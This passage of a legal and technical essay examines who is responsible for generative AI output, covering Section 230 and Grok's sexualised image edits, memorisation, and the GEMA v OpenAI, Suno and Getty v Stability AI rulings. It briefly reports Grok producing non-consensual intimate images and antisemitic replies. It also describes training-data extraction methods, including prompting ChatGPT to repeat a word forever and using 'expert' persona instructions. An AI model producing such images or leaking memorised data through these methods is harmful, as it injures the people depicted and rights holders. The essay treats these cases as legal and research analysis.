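xAI's best argument under this test is that Grok resembles the search engine. The user supplies the photograph and the unlawful aim, and the same editor will put a hat on anyone who wants one. The deleted "not" defeats the user's intention, whereas Grok fulfils it.

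The counterargument is stronger for edited pictures. The original photograph is lawful, and the instruction alone would harm the victim far less than the picture does. The result is unlawful because it includes a realistic image of a body that was not in the photograph, and the model produced that image. This looks like a material contribution, even though somebody requested it. DiResta and Szóka reach the same conclusion from the statute, writing that Grok develops the content at least "in part". Salvaggio quotes John Bergmayer of Public Knowledge, an advocacy group, who finds it disingenuous to call language models mere publishers of other people's content. Some scholars would extend the protection to generative systems, but the law's drafters disagree.

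Courts have begun to apply the test to generated material in cases about advertising. In 2024 a federal court in California let a businessman's claim against Meta proceed after scammers impersonated him in advertisements. He alleged that Meta's tools, including generative ones, determined how the finished advertisements looked. The Volokh Conspiracy (2026) quotes a later ruling that found the allegations in a similar case "stronger" because the plaintiffs also alleged that Meta had altered advertisements to get them seen more often. *Section 230 Doesn't Apply to Generative AI Enhancements to Ad Copy* (2026), on Eric Goldman's blog, offers one reading of *Bouck v. Meta*, in which Section 230 doesn't cover new material that a model adds to what a user or an index supplied. The plaintiffs in *Bouck* still lost on other grounds.

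These decisions are weak authority for Grok because they come from trial courts, concern advertisements, and were made at a stage when judges assume that a plaintiff's allegations are true. *US lawsuit over Grok sexual images of minors could test limits* (Miller, 2026) describes the teenagers' class action as a possible test of the question. The suits by Virginia and Oregon may largely avoid it because they concern what the companies themselves said about their safeguards, which is not information provided by somebody else. Section 230 also does not protect anyone from federal criminal charges.

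Congress addressed part of the problem in the Take It Down Act of 2025, which makes it a crime to knowingly publish intimate images without consent. Since May 2026, platforms have also had to remove such images when victims report them. DiResta and Szóka object that Congress wrote the act with hosting in mind. The act doesn't require xAI to stop Grok from making another picture from the same photograph, and it leaves victims to find and report each image.

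### Amplification, reflection and blame

Measuring whether a model amplifies or reflects a pattern in its training data is not a reliable way to decide whether the developer is responsible. People on both sides of these disputes still tend to blame the developer if the model amplifies the pattern and clear the developer if it reflects it.

Amplification shows at most that something between the baseline and the output made a difference. The developer may not have controlled it, since whoever runs an image model can raise the guidance, or may have had no reasonable way to foresee it. The apparent amplification may also shrink against a closer baseline, as it did for Stable Diffusion's captions. And amplification can be beneficial. If 70% of web pages answer a medical question correctly and a chatbot does so 99% of the time, the chatbot strongly amplifies the pattern in its data, and nobody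 objects. To blame the developer for amplification, a critic must also show that it was harmful and that the developer controlled it and could reasonably have foreseen it.

For similar reasons, a developer can still be responsible when its model only reflects its training data. Reflection means that the developer didn't make a pattern worse, which is sometimes all it is accused of. It doesn't mean that the developer had to collect that data, release that product or leave it unchecked. By xAI's own account, Grok's antisemitic replies reflected the threads they answered because the company had instructed it to reflect them. Many of the pictures from January 2026 were also faithful, and the problem with them was that they showed what the prompt described.

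Reflecting the training data is a better excuse when a developer could not have known what was in the data, or when people want an accurate record, as in a searchable archive of old newspapers. It is a poor excuse when the repetition itself is wrong. Where Section 230 does not apply, a newspaper that reprints a libel word for word is generally as liable as the one that first printed it, and copyright law exists to restrict exact copying.

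## Song lyrics in ChatGPT and the Munich ruling

OpenAI used the reflection argument to defend ChatGPT in a German case about exact copying. GEMA, the German collecting society for music, sued two OpenAI companies over the lyrics of nine songs. The Munich Regional Court (LG München I) ruled largely in GEMA's favour on 11 November 2025. In its judgment, *Unzulässige Vervielfältigung durch Memorisierung von Werken im und durch KI-Sprachmodell* (2025), the court decided whether a model contains its training texts and who makes the copy when a user asks for one.

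### How a model memorises a text

A model that returns a training text word for word reflects that text as closely as possible. The loss in pretraining is lowest when the model's probabilities match the proportions in the data. A sentence that begins "The engineer said" can continue in thousands of ways, so the model has to spread its probability over many words. But the second line of a famous song nearly always follows the first, so the loss is lowest when the model gives it a probability close to 1. Researchers call this kind of copying memorisation, and it can happen without any flaw in the training.

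A model is more likely to memorise a text that is repeated in its training data. Suppose a song has 300 tokens, and a model not trained on it gives each correct token a probability of 5%. The model's loss on the song is then 300 × −log(0.05), or about 900. Memorising the song removes nearly all of that loss, but if the song appears only once among billions of texts, this hardly affects the average. If 1,000 websites carry the song, the effect is 1,000 times as large. A small model has room to memorise only the texts that reduce the average loss most, while a larger one can also memorise texts that appear less often.

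In *Quantifying Memorization Across Neural Language Models* (2022), Nicholas Carlini and colleagues gave models the opening of a training passage and checked whether the next 50 tokens matched the original. The share of exact matches rose logarithmically with the model's size, the number of copies of the passage in the training data, and the length of the opening.

Researchers who don't have the training data can look at how certain the model is. The usual measure is perplexity, which is 1 if the model gives every token in the text a probability of 100%:

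perplexity = exp(average loss per token)

chance of an exact recital = (1 / perplexity)^(number of tokens)

At temperature 1, a model with a perplexity of 1.001 on a 100-token passage has a 90% chance of reproducing it exactly. The chance falls to 37% at a perplexity of 1.01 and to about one in 14,000 at 1.1. Low perplexity alone doesn't prove memorisation, since perplexity is also very low when a model counts from 1 to 100.

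Models memorise some texts far more than others. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models* (2025), A. Feder Cooper and colleagues found that the largest models they tested had not memorised most books, but that Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised the first Harry Potter novel and *1984* almost entirely. In the Munich case, GEMA put memorisation at 1% or more of the training data, while OpenAI called the reproduction of training text a "rare bug". Both could be right, because a model could memorise 1% of a ten-trillion-token dataset, or 100 billion tokens, while very few users ever ask for any of them.

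A model can also recite a text exactly and still distort the proportions in its data. GPT-4o, one of the two models in the Munich case, kept answering 42 when Jang and colleagues asked it for random numbers. To recite a song, a model has to choose the most likely word every time, but to reproduce a 70/30 split, it has to choose the less likely word three times in ten. Lowering the temperature makes the model choose the most likely word more often, so it recites the song more accurately and reproduces the split less accurately.

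### Nine songs and a riddle

The songs include "Atemlos" by Kristina Bach, "Männer" by Herbert Grönemeyer and three children's songs by Rolf Zuckowski. Both sides agreed that the lyrics were in the training data. GEMA's lawyers gave ChatGPT a song's title and asked for the words, or asked for the chorus and then the verses. ChatGPT did not search the web, so the words had to come from the model.

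ChatGPT returned large parts of five songs. For the other four it gave a recognisable passage, such as the chorus, and made up other parts. The shortest passage the court found worthy of protection was the 15-word opening of "Männer".

OpenAI objected that GEMA had provoked these answers by trying the prompts several times. GEMA had also used custom versions of ChatGPT whose instructions described an expert who knows all song lyrics and can reproduce them correctly and in full. According to OpenAI, this kept the model from responding neutrally.

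OpenAI submitted a riddle with 13 questions, each with a one-word answer, to show that a user can make a model produce almost anything. One question asked for six times six in figures, and another for the surname of Manuel, the goalkeeper in Germany's 2014 World Cup team. Together, the answers formed fragments of two of the songs.

The court accepted that users can provoke an output but thought the riddle supported GEMA. OpenAI's questions steered the model to every word, while GEMA's supplied little more than a title. In this passage, the court did not discuss the instructions about the expert, but its reasoning also covers them, because telling a model that it knows all lyrics doesn't supply the lyrics themselves.

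The objection about repeated attempts matters more for how often ChatGPT recites a song than for whether the model contains it. If a model produces a long lyric in only one of 100 attempts, most users who ask won't get it, but the match still can't be a coincidence.

### Whether the model is a copy

OpenAI's main defence was that a model doesn't store or copy particular texts. It argued that the model's parameters reflect relationships and patterns learned from all the tokens in the dataset, that no identifiable set of numbers in the model embodies "Atemlos", and that the probability of a particular sequence of words arises only when the model processes a prompt.

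LG München I relied on the fact that the lyrics are in the model in a form that allows someone to reproduce them, and held that it makes no difference whether one calls this storing, copying or reflecting. EU law defines reproduction broadly, and German courts apply the term to any physical record that can make a work perceptible, even if only with a device. An MP3 file is a copy of a recording although it discards part of the sound, and some JPEG files scatter the information about a picture. The court concluded that lyrics recorded as probabilities across many parameters can be a copy too.

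The comparison with an MP3 file is imperfect, because a player normally produces the same recording every time, while ChatGPT gave some of the lyrics with invented verses. A more serious worry is that the test could find lyrics in a model that doesn't contain them. If a model contained everything a user can get out of it, OpenAI's riddle would show that any model that can answer some arithmetic and football questions contains "Atemlos". The court avoids this result by relying on simple prompts and long matching passages. The simplicity of GEMA's prompts is therefore both evidence that the lyrics are in the model and a reason not to blame the user.

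OpenAI also relied on an exception for text and data mining, which allows people to copy works to analyse them automatically for patterns. Meese (2025) explains in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court applied the exception to copies made while preparing the training data, but not to the lyrics memorised during training. Copies that remain in the model serve no further analysis. The court added that if developers can't prevent memorisation, the exception doesn't cover training on copyrighted works. This could affect every developer that trains on such works without a licence, including those whose chatbots don't recite songs.

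### Who made the output

OpenAI's other defence was that the user alone makes the copy, because the prompt determines the content and starts the process. It also argued that an operator cannot know in advance what a model will generate.

German courts decide who made a reproduction by asking who had control over the act (*Tatherrschaft*), a concept from criminal law. LG München I found that OpenAI had this control because it ran the models, the lyrics had been selected as training data for them, and it was responsible for their architecture and for the memorisation. The models also generated the specific content of the answers. A user who only triggers this with a simple prompt doesn't become the maker of the copy.

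The court distinguished ChatGPT from online radio recorders, where the user counts as the maker of the copy and the service only supplies the equipment. Such recorders are closer to the pen in the dispute over Grok. The court also distinguished OpenAI from sales platforms, which are not responsible for the content of sellers' offers.

The court found that OpenAI had been at least negligent, because it had known about memorisation since 2021. That year Carlini and colleagues, one of whom worked at OpenAI, published a study in which they extracted more than 600 verbatim passages from GPT-2. OpenAI had helped them confirm that the passages came from the model's training data. The court also refused OpenAI a six-month grace period. GEMA had sent its formal warning a year earlier, and OpenAI itself said that training a new model takes six months.

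The argument about unpredictability is weak for memorised text. OpenAI could not know which user would ask for "Männer", but it could test what the model would output. The argument is stronger for the invented verses, because they depend more on chance.

The court ordered OpenAI to stop reproducing the lyrics in its models and outputs, disclose related revenue and pay damages, in an amount still to be settled. The court dismissed the claim that ChatGPT had violated the songwriters' personality rights by attributing altered lyrics to them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Regional Court of Munich I* (2025). The ruling isn't final. In September 2026, Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI (Regional Court Munich I)* still listed the case as pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich.

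### Getty's photographs and watermarks

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court (2025) of England and Wales reached the opposite conclusion about Stable Diffusion. The picture agency Getty Images had sued Stability AI for training the model on its photographs, reportedly more than 12 million. Getty dropped much of its case before the judgment. It accepted that there was no evidence of training in the UK, and SCL's *High Court issues eagerly-awaited judgment in Getty v Stability AI case* reports that it dropped its claim about copied photographs in the output after Stability blocked the relevant prompts.

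Getty's main remaining copyright claim was that Stability had imported an "infringing copy" by offering the model for download in the UK. Chambers' *Getty Images v Stability AI* explains that the term includes any article that would have infringed copyright if someone had made it in the UK. Getty argued that the model met this definition because Stability had copied photographs to make it.

Mrs Justice Joanna Smith accepted that something intangible, such as a model, can be an article, but she rejected the rest of the argument. In a passage reproduced by Wiggin (2025), she wrote that after training "the Model itself does not store any of those Copyright Works", and that the weights are only the product of patterns and features learned during training. OpenAI gave a similar account in Munich, without success.

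The two courts differ partly because they heard different arguments. William Fry's *Getty Images v Stability AI* points out that Getty never claimed that Stable Diffusion stores its photographs. The London judge therefore did not have to decide whether a model that can reproduce a particular work contains a copy of it. GEMA did claim that the lyrics were stored in the model, and it offered nine songs as evidence.

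The models differ too. An early version of Stable Diffusion takes up about 4 gigabytes and was trained on about 2 billion pictures with English captions. That is about 2 bytes per picture, so the model can't have stored more than a tiny fraction of them. But in *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models* (2023), Carlini and colleagues used the captions of 350,000 heavily duplicated training pictures as prompts and obtained about 100 near-exact copies. The judge's description is therefore right about nearly all the pictures, but the few exceptions would probably count as copies in the model under the Munich test.

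The courts were closer on responsibility for the output. Getty claimed trade mark infringement because some of Stable Diffusion's pictures carried watermarks like those that Getty and its subsidiary iStock put on their photographs. According to Mondaq's *Getty Image loses copyright infringement claim against Stability AI*, the judge held Stability responsible for the watermarks, rather than the user who wrote the prompt, because Stability controlled the training data.

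A watermark is an easier case than a lyric, since hardly anyone who asks for a photograph wants an agency's name across it. It also shows the effect of repetition, because each photograph may appear only a few times in the training data, but the same mark appears on a great many of them. Stability knew about the problem. Paul, Weiss' *Getty Images v Stability AI* notes that the judge referred to internal messages about how common the watermarks were.

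The trade mark ruling is narrow. Law360's *Getty Gets Pyrrhic Victory In UK Stability AI Case* (2025) reports that it concerned a handful of pictures and that the judge found only one infringing copy of Getty's own watermark. Both companies claimed victory, according to Lewis Silkin's *A mark of progress* (2025), and Getty said it would use the findings of fact in its American lawsuit. An appeal was pending in May 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *Getty Images (US) Inc v. Stability AI Ltd (High Court)*.

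### Longer prompts

In a second GEMA case, the prompts contained much more than a title. On 31 July 2026, LG München I (2026) ruled against Suno, an American company whose software generates music. GEMA's staff and lawyers had entered the complete original lyrics of six songs, along with their titles and styles, such as "80s, Synth pop", but had not specified a melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. The court still ordered Suno to stop reproducing adaptations of the songs in its output. It also prohibited Suno from copying the songs for training in the United States and from storing them in its model in Germany.

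GEMA had to try some prompts many times. It entered the one for "Atemlos" 176 times and the one for "Mambo No. 5" four times. Suno makes two recordings per prompt, so GEMA had 352 recordings of "Atemlos" to choose from. If only one recording in 100 resembled the original, a search of that size would still find at least one with a probability of

1 − 0.99^352 ≈ 97%

GEMA said that its other attempts had also produced infringing recordings and that it had picked the most blatant ones. If so, the selection makes a typical recording seem closer to the original than it is, but it doesn't overstate the evidence that the model contains the melody.

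*German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026), in the Freelance, published by a branch of Britain's National Union of Journalists, reports that the court again compared the model to JPEG and MP3 files, and says this directly contradicts the Getty ruling. The court applied American law to the claim about training in the United States and spent 30 pages on fair use.

The table compares what the user and the model contributed in each case.

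| Output | The user supplied | The model supplied | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's riddle | Clues to every word | The answers | Possibly the user |
| Lyrics from ChatGPT | Little more than a title | The lyrics | OpenAI |
| Music from Suno | Lyrics, title and style | The melody and the rest of the music | Suno |
| Watermarks from Stable Diffusion | A description of a picture | The watermark | Stability AI |

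Whether a prompt contains the protected material seems to matter more than how long it is. Suno's users typed in the lyrics of whole songs, but the music came from the model. Someone who pastes a lyric into ChatGPT and asks for it back would presumably be responsible for the copy, however short the instruction.

Elaborate prompts that contain none of the text are harder to judge. In a 2023 study that the court cites as evidence of OpenAI's knowledge, Milad Nasr and colleagues told ChatGPT to repeat a single word forever, and after a while it sometimes began to recite training data. The user deliberately makes the model malfunction but doesn't know which text will appear. In the first Munich judgment, the court says only that an operator could lose control over the act when a user provokes an output, and it does not define provocation. If provocation means supplying the content, the operator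 remains responsible here, but if it means bypassing the product's normal operation, the user may be responsible instead. Even then, OpenAI would remain responsible for the copy in the model, since it exists before anyone writes a prompt.

American courts might assign responsibility differently. In *Cartoon Network v. CSC Holdings* (2008), a federal appeals court held that customers of a cable company's remote video recorder made the recordings themselves, because they gave the command and the system carried it out automatically. An AI company could argue that its users also make the copies themselves. But the cable customers chose a particular broadcast, which the recorder copied without adding anything, whereas a ChatGPT user gives a title and the model supplies the lyrics.

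The question also arises when someone wants to own an output. Gesetze Bayern (2026), Bavaria's legal database, records an argument from a Munich case that AI is more than a tool, because its users "commission" a picture much as they would from another person and don't control the details. This argument is awkward for an AI company that blames users for infringing output. Treating users as the makers of infringing output also strengthens their claim to be the authors of output that doesn't infringe.

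### Stereotypes and falsehoods

The courts' reasoning about control applies well to stereotypes, such as Stable Diffusion's tendency to depict engineers as men. Users didn't ask for that skew, so it resembles the watermarks more than the lyrics.

The Munich court's reasoning about copies doesn't apply to stereotypes. The court could compare an answer with one original and rule out coincidence, but a stereotype shows up only across many pictures, and its size depends on the baseline used. More importantly, a copyright owner has the right to forbid copying, while nobody has a similar right over the share of women among pictured engineers. Someone harmed by a stereotype usually has to rely on another law, such as a ban on discrimination in hiring, and show that the model affected a decision the law covers.

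Falsehoods are another case, because a model can invent a statement that appears nowhere in its training data. The developer then can't defend the statement as a reflection of the data, but the choice of data also explains less of the output. The Munich court's point that the model generated the specific content would still count against the developer. A claimant would have to meet the conditions of another area of law, such as defamation, which protects reputations rather than the accuracy of information in general.

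GEMA lost its claim over ChatGPT putting songwriters' names to lyrics that it had partly made up. The court held that the personality right in question protects people from being credited with someone else's work, and that these texts were still altered versions of the songwriters' own. It found that any harm concerned their professional lives and was not serious enough for an exception. It did not hold users responsible for the attributions. For two of the songs, ChatGPT had named the band instead of the writers, so the claim failed at the outset.

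Copyright law can favour the less accurate answer. OpenAI argued that nearly all the disputed outputs were hallucinations rather than faithful copies, but the court rejected this because the original lyrics were still recognisable. If ChatGPT had invented all the lyrics it gave for "Männer", GEMA would have had no copyright claim over the answer, but a user who wanted the real lyrics would have been worse off.
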